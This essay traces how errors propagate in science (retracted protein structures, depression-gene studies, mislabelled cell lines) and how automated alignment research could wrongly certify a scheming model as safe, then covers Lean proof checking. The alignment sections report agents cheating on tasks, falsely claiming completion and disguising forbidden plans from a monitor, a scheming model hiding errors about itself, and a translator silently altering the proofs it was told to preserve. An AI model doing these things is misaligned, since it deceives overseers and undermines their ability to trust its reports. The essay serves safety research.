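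*Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) reproduced the mistake by reversing the sign in data from two other proteins. The statistics that crystallographers usually rely on were almost the same with either sign. In a detailed map, at a resolution of 1.8 ångströms, the mistake would be easy to see because the protein's helices twist the wrong way. At 4.5 ångströms, the resolution of the first MsbA structure, the direction of the twist is very hard to see.

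The free R factor was a warning sign. It measures how badly a model fits data that researchers held back while refining it, like a test set in machine learning, and for MsbA it was high. Chang's group attributed this to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which lowered the free R factor by 7 percentage points. The held-back data were also not fully independent, because the crystal contained several nearly identical copies of the protein, so data points chosen at random for the test were related to points used in the fitting. Jeffrey concludes that getting the number into a publishable range seems to have mattered more than checking the model against the map.

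Each later paper used new experimental data, which could have exposed the mistake. But Chang's group processed the data with the same faulty step, and the earlier structures biased how they read the new maps, so none of the three MsbA structures was real evidence that the others were correct.

Other scientists had evidence against the structures long before anyone found the cause. Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, said his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why" (Gawrylewski, *Retractions unsettle structural bio*). Another laboratory had published a structure of EmrE from electron microscopy in 2003, a year before Chang's first one, and the two were completely different (Korkhov and Tate, 2009, *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE*). *And the second shall be first* (Petsko, 2007) reports that a number of scientists could not publish results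 that seemed to contradict Chang's structures, and that at least one had a grant application rejected for the same reason.

In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher published a more detailed structure of a protein related to MsbA that was plainly incompatible with Chang's. Chang's group then found the sign error. In December, Chang, Roth and colleagues withdrew the three *Science* papers (*Retraction*, 2006), and the other two retractions followed in 2007. The correction took just over five years, during which the five papers collected 729 citations, by Gawrylewski's count.

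With the sign corrected, one of the two recalculated EmrE structures agrees very well with the one from electron microscopy. Korkhov and Tate argue that the other still shows the protein in an unnatural shape because of a fault in the sample, not the software.

### The serotonin-transporter gene and depression

Chang's error was in about ten lines of code. The false premise in research on "depression genes" came from many small studies, not from any single calculation.

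The gene SLC6A4 codes for a protein that carries serotonin into brain cells. A stretch of DNA that helps control the gene, called 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long version, and early studies linked this variation to depression. After other groups got inconsistent results, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported in 2003 that stressful events were more strongly associated with depression in people who carried the short version. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by July 2018.

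This idea was reasonable, but it made the premise harder to refute. If a study found no effect, critics could say it had measured the wrong kind of stress or depression.

*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) tested the 18 most-studied candidate genes in data from 621,214 people, with the main analyses registered in advance. 5-HTTLPR had no detectable effect on any measure of depression. In 32 tests of whether it interacted with trauma or poverty, the smallest p-value was 0.041. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that small about three times in four. Childhood trauma was associated with 66% higher odds of depression, so the data were good enough to show a known influence. As a set, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

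Defenders of the earlier findings argue that small studies measure depression and stress more carefully than large ones. Border and colleagues simulated the effect of bad measurement and found that even if a coin toss had decided half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records, they would almost certainly have detected an effect that a study of 1,000 people would have an even chance of finding. Their test was still limited because they inferred each person's version of 5-HTTLPR from other DNA markers instead of measuring it directly, and because the participants in the stress analyses were all British residents of European ancestry.

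In a review of 103 studies of interactions between candidate genes and the environment, the median sample was 345 people. A study of that size would detect the strongest single variant from a recent scan of the whole genome about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false-positive rate expected if there were no effect. Detecting that variant with 80% probability would take about 34,100 people. Yet 96% of the first reports in the review were statistically significant, compared with 27% of the attempts to replicate them. One would expect such a gap from the selective publication that Nissen and colleagues modelled.

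Pooling the published studies could not correct this, because that set of studies was already biased. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, lists five meta-analyses of 5-HTTLPR and depression, of which three found a significant effect and two did not.

Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR* (2019) reports 450 earlier studies, most of them positive. Nearly sixteen years passed between Caspi's paper and the large test, although many geneticists had given up on candidate genes well before then. In CU Boulder's *Do ‘depression genes’ exist?* (2019), the senior author, Matthew Keller, blames researchers in other fields, including psychology, for continuing to pursue the idea with small samples. Larger datasets eventually changed this, and by 2019 anyone with a hypothesis about a common variant could test it on more than 100,000 people. The old studies are still in use. In June 2026,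 *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* reviewed candidate-gene interactions, with a warning that large effects from any one common variant are unlikely.

### Cells with the wrong name

A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, and researchers share these lines between groups. HeLa cells, which came from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer in 1951, grow so vigorously that a few strays can take over another culture. In 1967, Stanley Gartler showed that HeLa cells had replaced 18 lines that researchers believed to be something else. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*, a review from January 2026, reports that colleagues reacted with disbelief and resentment.

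In *The ghosts of HeLa*, Horbach and Halffman (2017) searched for papers that used any of 451 misidentified cell lines for which no genuine stock is known. They found 32,755 papers, which other authors had cited more than 500,000 times. More than half of the papers date from 2000 or later, over thirty years after Gartler's warning. Up to a tenth may be false hits, but the search also missed papers that do not name their cells in the title, abstract or keywords.

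Exposing a misidentified cell line did little to stop its use. A laboratory introduced ALVA-31 as a new prostate cancer line in 1993, and in 2001 geneticists found that it was identical to an older one, PC-3. Horbach and Halffman found 22 later papers that refer to ALVA-31. Researchers had used the cells in 20 of them, and only two papers mention the misidentification. One group tried to make sure that its ALVA-31 result was not peculiar to one cell type by repeating the experiments in PC-3 cells, which are the same line.

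A DNA profile can establish a cell line's identity, and the standard method has existed since 2001. *Cell line authentication* reports that when a journal began to ask for such evidence, around 65% of 747 manuscripts arrived without valid documents. Of the 4,138 human cell lines in the 747 manuscripts, 216 (5.2%) were misidentified. A public database now lists 126 of the 216 as having no genuine stock, so authors could catch more than half of these errors by looking up the cell line's name.

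### Citing a result and depending on it

These totals are not counts of false results. A later result depends on an earlier one if it would lose some of its support if the earlier one turned out to be false. Someone who only mentioned the MsbA structure in an introduction may have lost nothing when Chang retracted it, but someone who used it to explain why a mutation disables the protein lost the explanation and kept the measurements. Likewise, the results of an experiment that needed human cells of any kind may still hold after the cells are found to be HeLa.

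Slate Star Codex mentions a less obvious example from the serotonin-transporter case. A meta-analysis of 15 studies found that 5-HTTLPR affects how well patients respond to common antidepressants, and a later analysis relied directly on that result to conclude that testing patients for it would be cost-effective. But a gene could affect the response to a drug without affecting the risk of depression, and Border and colleagues did not test drug response. Their study removes much of the reason for expecting such an effect but does not refute it, so Slate Star Codex goes too far in dismissing the whole literature because of that one paper.

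Studies also commonly depend on earlier work that they don't cite. A laboratory can use a mislabelled cell line and never cite the paper that introduced it, so Horbach and Halffman had to search for the names of the lines as well as for citations.

Citation can also give a claim authority that its evidence doesn't justify. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg studied the claim that the protein β-amyloid builds up in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a wasting disease. He mapped 242 papers on the claim and the 675 citations between them. Only a handful of the papers contained relevant experiments. Authors often cited the experiments that supported the claim and largely ignored those that weakened it. Reviews with no data of their own repeated the claim, and some papers cited a hypothesis as if it were an established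 fact.

Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of citations supporting the claim. These chains led back to the same few experiments, so nearly all of them added no new evidence. He showed that researchers in the field trusted the claim more than the evidence justified, but not that the claim was false.

β-amyloid is better known from Alzheimer's disease, where a retraction has started an argument about dependence. In 2006, Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a particular cluster of the protein, amyloid-beta star 56, impaired memory when they gave it to rats. The journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* in 2022 that another neuroscientist, Matthew Schrag, had found signs of doctored images. The authors' retraction came in 2024, after eighteen years and roughly 2,500 citations. Ashe agreed to it but maintained that the paper's conclusions still held.

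Critics say that the paper drew money and years of work towards similar clusters. Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that the build-up of β-amyloid drives the disease, reply that the hypothesis is more than a decade older than the paper. Its main support, they say, comes from inherited mutations that affect β-amyloid and cause Alzheimer's at an early age. The two sides are partly answering different questions. On a dependency graph, the retraction removes one support from the claim that soluble clusters damage memory and does little to weaken the wider hypothesis. But a paper can also influence which experiments people run, which a graph of premises doesn't show.

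### What carries over to AI programs

**Shared tools** pose the same danger in automated research. Jeffrey recommends software that many laboratories use and have tested, because a private program has few users to notice its faults. A script that thousands of agents load has as many users as a standard package, but if the agents are copies of one model, they may be little better than a single user at noticing its faults.

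Faster research does more damage when it builds on a false finding, unless correction speeds up too. If agents produced ten results a day with one faulty tool, those results would outnumber the 729 citations of Chang's papers after 73 days. Agents could find some errors just as quickly, since Jeffrey's test needs only existing data and a computer. But Dawson and Locher had to grow crystals, and the large genetic test needed DNA from hundreds of thousands of volunteers. Agents will have more time to build on errors that only new measurements can expose.

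Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, argued in an August 2026 essay that errors already spread through the literature faster than corrections. He believes language models make this worse because a claim looks better supported each time a model repeats it. He gives good evidence that correction is slow, noting that authors were still citing a falsified trial of omega-3 supplements favourably 11 years after its retraction. He offers much less evidence on how much AI has added to the problem.

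An automated research program has one clear advantage in its logs. If it records every file that an agent loads, its operators can list within minutes the results that used a faulty tool. Jeffrey, by contrast, could not inspect Chang's software because the source code was unavailable. The cell-line case shows that a public list of errors is not enough, because people don't consult it. Software can block a withdrawn dataset from loading, whereas nobody could stop a laboratory from thawing a mislabelled vial. But a log of files would not reveal the subtler influence in Chang's laboratory, where old structures affected how people read new maps.

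Rival groups may be the hardest safeguard to replace. Dawson and Locher had their own protein, crystals and software, and Schrag had no part in the work he questioned. A second team of agents in the same company may not be as independent. Human rivalry was far from perfect, since referees and grant panels turned away people whose data contradicted Chang's structures. A reviewing agent that rejects any result in conflict with the accepted record would repeat that mistake on every project at once. Its operators could instead instruct it to recheck both results whenever a new one conflicts with an accepted one.

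## How could automated alignment research reach a confident but false conclusion?

Researchers gave up Chang's protein structures and the depression-gene findings after new data contradicted them. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, may not get such data in time. The clearest evidence that a model is scheming would be harm it does after deployment, but developers need to know before they deploy it. In a paper from May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argue that an automated research program could confidently conclude that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of its agents is trying to mislead anyone.

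### From Agent N to Agent N+1

The program they describe ends in an overall safety assessment, which draws on a whole body of research to estimate the probability that an AI system is not scheming. It could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. Developers want the assessment to show a low risk, but it also has to be calibrated. For example, about 5% of the models given a 5% chance of scheming should be schemers.

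Each model in the sequence helps assess its successor, starting with an Agent 0 that researchers have confirmed is not scheming. The hope is that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor can do the research needed to align it. The new model will then join the research, so each assessment also has to estimate whether people can judge the new model's work well enough to assess the one after it.

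Suppose the developers deploy Agent 3 because its assessment missed that it was scheming. Agent 3 then runs experiments on Agent 4 and helps write the next assessment. An honest agent might find and report an error in a dataset, but Agent 3 has a reason to keep quiet about the error about itself.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the first wrong assessment could arise without any sabotage, from fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise. A task is fuzzy if nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer right, and hard to supervise if people's judgement of the answers is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, but people do it reliably. They are much less reliable at deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's hidden goals. An agent trained on people's judgements will learn their mistakes too.

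One such task is choosing what to measure. Researchers can't safely give an advanced model the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they use proxies such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much these proxies reveal about the advanced model.

A faulty proxy metric can spread errors through a whole line of research. Suppose an agent proposes to measure scheming by how often a model mentions a hidden goal in its written reasoning. Other agents then test training methods and build on the ones that lower the count. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training a model not to express bad intentions in its reasoning hid its cheating without removing it. A faulty metric, unlike a bug in a shared script, also affects which methods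 agents keep, because they select those that score best, including any that exploit the fault.

### Ten reassuring papers

People can also draw a false conclusion from papers that are all sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each with some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, roughly the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to play. The figures below are invented because Bowkis and colleagues give none.

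Before reading the papers, the assessors think there is a 30% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming. Each of the ten studies has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the agent is not scheming and a 45% chance if it is, so one reassuring result favours "not scheming" by 2 to 1. All ten results are reassuring. If the results are independent, the ratios multiply to 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.04%.

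Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong. In that case the studies can't tell a schemer from an honest model, and each has a 90% chance of a reassuring result either way. A model that isn't scheming produces n reassuring results with probability 0.9^n, whether or not the theory is right. For a scheming model, the probability is 0.8 × 0.45^n + 0.2 × 0.9^n. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the strength of the evidence:

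1 / (0.2 + 0.8/2^n)

For ten papers this is about 5 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 8%, nearly 200 times the assessors' figure.

| Reassuring papers | Ratio if independent | Chance of scheming | Ratio with the shared theory | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 17.6% | 1.7 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 5.1% | 3.3 | 11.4% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.3% | 4.4 | 8.8% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.04% | 5.0 | 7.9% |
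| 20 | about 1 million | 0.00004% | 5.0 | 7.9% |

As the number of papers grows, 0.8/2^n shrinks towards zero but the 0.2 stays, so the ratio can never exceed 1/0.2, or 5 to 1. If the theory is wrong, a scheming model will pass the next study as easily as an honest one, so a pass does not help rule out a scheming model in that case.

A different kind of evidence can overcome this limit. If five of the ten papers relied on a second theory, with an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the ratio would be about 20 to 1 and the chance of scheming about 2%. An experiment that tested the original theory and reduced its chance of being wrong from 20% to 5% would help about as much. Either would be stronger evidence than another thousand papers that rely on the original theory.

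The 20% is the chance that the theory is wrong if the model is scheming. This may be higher than the chance that the theory is wrong in general, because a schemer could be the kind of model it fails to describe. If this chance were 50%, the limit would be 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming would stay near 18%.

The limit also depends on a wrong theory giving reassuring results as consistently as a right one. If each study had only a 50% chance of a reassuring result when the theory was wrong, ten reassuring results in a row would be strong evidence that the theory was right, and the ratio would be about 600 to 1. A shared mistake is therefore most dangerous when it makes the studies agree consistently.

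In a real program, nobody would know these probabilities, and some of the links between results would be hard to find. Results can be linked through the agents' shared training, the reviewers' shared biases or a common method. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal the link. If you toss two fair coins and record each result and whether they match, knowing one of those three facts doesn't help you guess another, but knowing two tells you the third. Links can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

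### Is alignment research like other science?

Carlsmith is more hopeful about the individual studies. He groups research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a score has improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. He counts mathematics as normal science because people can check proofs reliably. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, people can do little except think and argue, and they often fail to agree.

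Much alignment research is normal science by this standard. For example, Betley and colleagues found that language models became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Other researchers can repeat the experiment, change the code and test competing explanations. They can also look inside the model, and often get results much faster than a biologist could. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to automate other sciences, so Carlsmith expects them to work on many of the same evaluation problems.

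Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than this suggests. He accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, and that errors there can do more harm. A company can retry a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety case. The ten-paper problem arises when the evidence is combined, after the experiments he is optimistic about.

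The main disagreement is whether later experiments will expose the bad judgements behind earlier ones. Biologists also make such judgements, and a wrong interpretation often leads to a prediction that fails. That is a good reason to expect many mistakes in alignment research to be found eventually. It is less reassuring for a particular deployment decision, because someone has to think of testing the prediction, and it has to fail before the decision is made. Reviewers can check an objection once an agent raises it, but they have no comparable way to check an agent's claim that there are no other objections.

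### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tested automated research on problems with measurable answers. Agents looked for ways to train small open-weight models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

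Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of the literature and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. The system froze this paper before the agent saw the method's results, so the agent couldn't change its explanation to fit them. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts such as training on benchmark data. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.

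The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. If training raised a model's honesty from 40% of cases to 70%, the method had closed half of the gap. The score combined the three to five benchmarks for each behaviour using a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In nearly all cases they also appeared in Petri, an automated audit in which one language model generates scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. When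 agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise, which supports the concern about relying on one flawed metric.

The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours the researchers had made proposals for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

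In another experiment, closer to the sequence from Agent N to Agent N+1, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the 65% was measured with the Petri audit, which Sonnet 5 was optimising against, whereas in the main experiments Petri was a held-out test.

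The claim that the methods preserved the models' general abilities is also weaker than it appears. The system rejected a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on one of three ability tests lay entirely below the original model's. With samples this small, a drop of around 10 percentage points could pass. According to the appendix to the web version by Chen and colleagues, scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop could be chance, but if the ten comparisons were independent and a rise were as likely as a fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. Several comparisons share a model and all use the same questions, so chance would probably produce ten drops more often than that. Even so, the ten drops together are much better evidence of a real loss than any one of them.

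The PDF's abstract describes the methods as "preserving general capability", while the web summary has "largely preserving". An agent that copied the PDF's wording into its notes would pass on a premise that the appendix gives good reason to doubt.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the audits, and language models also scored some of the benchmarks. Any blind spot common to Claude models could therefore affect the research, the monitoring and the audits. People had chosen and validated the benchmarks, so the agents didn't have to provide that safeguard. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that people already know how to measure, and leave unknown or rare failures for future work. The study is good evidence that agents can find effective methods once such measures exist, but it did not require them to decide whether a model was safe.

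### Are AI errors harder to find than human ones?

Human alignment researchers also choose bad proxies and overlook shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect these problems to be worse with AI, and the evidence varies from one reason to the next.

The most important cause is optimisation pressure. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 results, and reviewers catch 90% of the 50 easy errors and 10% of the 50 hard ones. They find 50 errors and miss 50. Suppose training the agent against their verdicts then removes all the easy errors and none of the hard ones. The reviewers now find only 5 errors and miss 45, so the agent seems ten times more reliable even though almost as many errors go undetected as before.

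Bowkis and colleagues do not measure this effect. They cite company figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents may fake success when they can't achieve it, but not that people fail to notice. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

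Anthropic's experiment gives more direct evidence that agents sometimes work against a reviewer. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer, and one agent planned to defend its imitation of a benchmark as "a generic pressure pattern". None of the eight attempts reached the top three for its behaviour. The monitoring could detect these cases partly because it had access to the agents' reasoning, and the count excludes any cheating it missed.

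Shared mistakes are the best supported of the five concerns, because researchers have measured how often different models agree on the same wrong answer. Anthropic's agents also converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach, and for power-seeking 95% did. But the agents read the same survey and could copy one another's code, so people working under the same conditions might have converged too.

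The volume of research is already a practical problem. Chen and colleagues required the short papers because the agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. More papers also mean more possible connections between them for an assessor to miss.

The other two reasons are more speculative. Reviewers may overlook mistakes that no person would make, such as the file name scheming_test.py, but an unfamiliar mistake could also be easier to notice because it looks odd. Future alignment methods may depend on arguments that people can't follow, but this is a prediction about much more capable systems. Bowkis and colleagues do not report a direct test of the overall claim, which would involve giving the same reviewers comparable human and AI research with known errors and counting how many they caught in each.

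### Ways to make the assessment more reliable

People can't train agents to make these judgements well just by approving or rejecting their answers, because that feedback is unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives, neither of which is ready.

Developers could train agents on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill transfers to a harder one, such as designing better tests. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, however, the agents will learn to predict the wrong thing. Carlsmith suggests studying transfer at levels of difficulty that people can still check. If training on easy physics problems reliably improves performance on moderate ones, that is some evidence that it will also improve performance on hard ones. This assumes that the pattern continues to problems whose answers nobody can check.

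Scalable oversight uses AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't judge alone. In debate, for instance, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides a narrower point they disagree on. Existing methods are poorly suited to safety assessments because they rely on the answers to smaller questions being easy to recombine. In the ten-paper example, a person could correctly judge that each paper is worth 2 to 1, and a method that multiplied these verdicts would still give 1,024 to 1.

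Mapping shared assumptions would help with that problem. Safety engineers have proposed Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that record how the probability of each claim depends on others. The ten-paper calculation is a very small network of this kind, in which the results depend on both the model's nature and the shared theory. To draw such a diagram, assessors would have to estimate the probability that the theory is wrong. They couldn't include an assumption that nobody has noticed, but they could add a general allowance for one.

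Bowkis and colleagues also propose condensing the research, a process they call compactification. An agent would periodically write a few new papers meant to capture the findings of a large body of work. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The accuracy of its predictions would determine the new papers' score, and developers could train agents to improve that score. People would then have a few papers to check instead of thousands.

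This could make careful human review possible again and, unlike letting an agent pick out the most important papers, would give a lower score to a version that left out major findings. But the score measures agreement with the original conclusions, whether or not they are true. If all ten papers assumed a false theory, an excellent condensed version would lead the second agent to the same false conclusions. The condensed version might even omit the theory without lowering its score, because a second agent with the same training could take the theory for granted and predict the conclusions anyway.

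Condensing the papers also doesn't change the strength of the evidence. A single paper that perfectly summarised all ten would still favour "not scheming" by 5 to 1, although nobody would be tempted to count the same evidence more than once. The proposal would be more useful if the second agent came from a different developer and had to predict the results of new experiments as well as old conclusions, because part of the score would then depend on evidence from outside the original research.

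Researchers can test all of these ideas on problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished too recently for a model to have seen it in training, or tasks that only experts can judge. Carlsmith proposes leaving recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. To test aggregation, researchers could ask agents to forecast groups of related events and check whether the forecasts account for the connections between the events.

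Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team hides mistakes in a large collection of papers and another team searches for them with AI assistance. This would show which mistakes get past which kinds of review. The hidden mistakes could include a false assumption shared by many papers as well as faults in single ones. However, the first team could hide only the kinds of mistake it could think of, so the results might overstate how well reviewers would catch mistakes that nobody expects.

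## Can machine-checked proofs provide a base that is safe to build on?

People and language models both miss mistakes when they review research, but a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof if it is written in a sufficiently exact formal language. A program for writing mathematics this way is called a proof assistant. OpenAI and many mathematicians now use one called Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

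A theorem in Lean has a formal statement of the claim and a proof term, which spells out the derivation using Lean's basic rules and earlier theorems. Proof terms are tedious to write, so people and AI agents mostly use tactics, commands that search for and build a proof term. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished term against the statement. Tactics can have bugs and a language model can write nonsense, but a working kernel rejects any term that doesn't prove the statement.

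Here is a short example with a gap in it:

```lean
theorem gap_one (n : Nat) : n < n + 1 := by
  sorry

theorem gap_two (n : Nat) : n < n + 1 + 1 :=
  Nat.lt_trans (gap_one n) (gap_one (n + 1))

#print axioms gap_two
-- 'gap_two' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The first theorem states that every natural number is smaller than the next one, but its proof has been postponed with the word "sorry". The second theorem uses the first one twice, to get n < n + 1 and n + 1 < n + 1 + 1, and combines these results with a library theorem, Nat.lt_trans. Its own derivation is complete, so Lean's editor puts a blue double tick beside it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that this tick appears even when a premise is unfinished.

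The last line of code lists every axiom the theorem depends on. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean records the gap as an axiom called sorryAx, which would appear in the list even if the gap were a hundred theorems back in the chain. If the author replaces "sorry" with "exact Nat.lt_add_one n", which cites a proved library theorem, Lean reports that gap_two does not depend on any axioms.

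Many Lean proofs rely on three standard axioms, which the Lean manual describes as benign. Any other axiom needs an explanation, because a false axiom undermines everything that depends on it. Some proofs pass a long calculation to compiled code, which Lean's kernel doesn't check. Since version 4.29, Lean's main tactics for doing this add a separate axiom for each calculation.

In the earlier example of a 50-step chain with a 2% error rate per step, all the steps were correct only 36% of the time. Dependency depth matters much less in Lean because the same kernel checks every derivation. Suppose the kernel has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a fault that could let an invalid proof through. If the list of axioms is clean, the chance that a chain contains an invalid derivation is at most one in 10,000, whether the chain has 50 steps or 50,000.

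A badly stated intermediate result can't invalidate later proofs. If an agent proves a weaker lemma than it intended, Lean will accept the next proof only if the weaker lemma is enough. People therefore need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses. This protection applies only while the results stay in Lean. An agent that builds on an English summary of a lemma may be relying on something nobody has proved, and each new translation can introduce another error.

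### Errors in published mathematics

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, turned to proof assistants after finding mistakes in his own work. In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), he describes a paper he wrote in 1992–93 that became part of the basis for his theory of motivic cohomology. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research. In 1999–2000, while lecturing on the subject, Voevodsky found that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and the lemma could not be saved as stated. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for every application, and he published the corrected argument in 2006.

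Another error lasted longer. In 1998, Carlos Simpson presented a counterexample to a result that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published in 1989, but he couldn't identify the mistake in their proof. Until the autumn of 2013, Voevodsky remained sure that the proof was right. He concluded that mathematicians rarely check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Readers may place the same kind of trust in an AI agent's proofs, since these are written in the style of correct proofs.

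In December 2020, Peter Scholze asked Lean users to formalise a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about "liquid" vector spaces, which they hoped would bring new algebraic tools to the study of the real numbers. He wanted the proof checked before others built on it. He doubted that anyone else had read it in detail, and he expected people to use the theorem without examining its proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed.

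The project became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the part that worried Scholze most within about six months, and the whole theorem by July 2022. Commelin also found a simpler replacement for one of the proof's harder ingredients. The team proved familiar facts about their formal definitions to show that the definitions had the intended meaning.

### Does the formal statement say what its author meant?

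The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In ordinary mathematics, Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes states that no natural numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a careless translation has an easy counterexample, 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Subtraction can also cause errors, because 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of problems stated in Lean, classifies 103 of its recorded misformalisations (35%) as oversights about how Lean represents numbers and operations. Other errors came from the source text.

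Language models now do much of the work of translating informal mathematics into formal statements, which is called autoformalisation. In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of one system's formalisations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way. For example, a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum as long as the set isn't empty. A translation that omits this condition is false, but it still compiles as a statement.

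That version is false for the empty set, so Lean will not accept a proof of it from the standard axioms. But an agent could still assume the statement, planning to prove it later, and build on it. The list of axioms would reveal that assumption, but not a misstatement that is true and much easier to prove than the intended claim.

Agents that search for provable statements will tend to find ones that are easy to prove only because they were formalized incorrectly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 formal conjectures are trivial for this reason. An agent proves all 20, along with 5% of the other 980, or 49. Then 20 of its 69 proofs, or 29%, are for the wrong statement, even though only 2% of the conjectures were faulty and the kernel checked every proof correctly.

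A translator can also fix an error that it should have preserved, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls silent correction. *LeanSide* (2026) measured the problem in a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and explains the results in ordinary language. Experts judged its handling unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the Lean statement would not compile until the system fixed the slip. It did this despite being told to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. If an automated research program used such a system to check written proofs, the translations would be least reliable for the steps that contained errors.

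Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation. The inequality is true, but the original proof is still wrong.

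Bastounis and colleagues then compared the written and Lean versions of a much longer proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, released in September 2026 with a Lean formalisation, presented an AI-generated proof that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where they break down. One lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest theorem in Lean needs m + 5. Another bound has a different formula and derivation in each version.

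The mismatch doesn't mean the result is false, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI replies that its models may have produced two distinct proofs (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*). An agent can rely on the main theorem if its formal statement is right, but if it uses the paper's m + 4 bound, it is relying on a premise that Lean has not checked.

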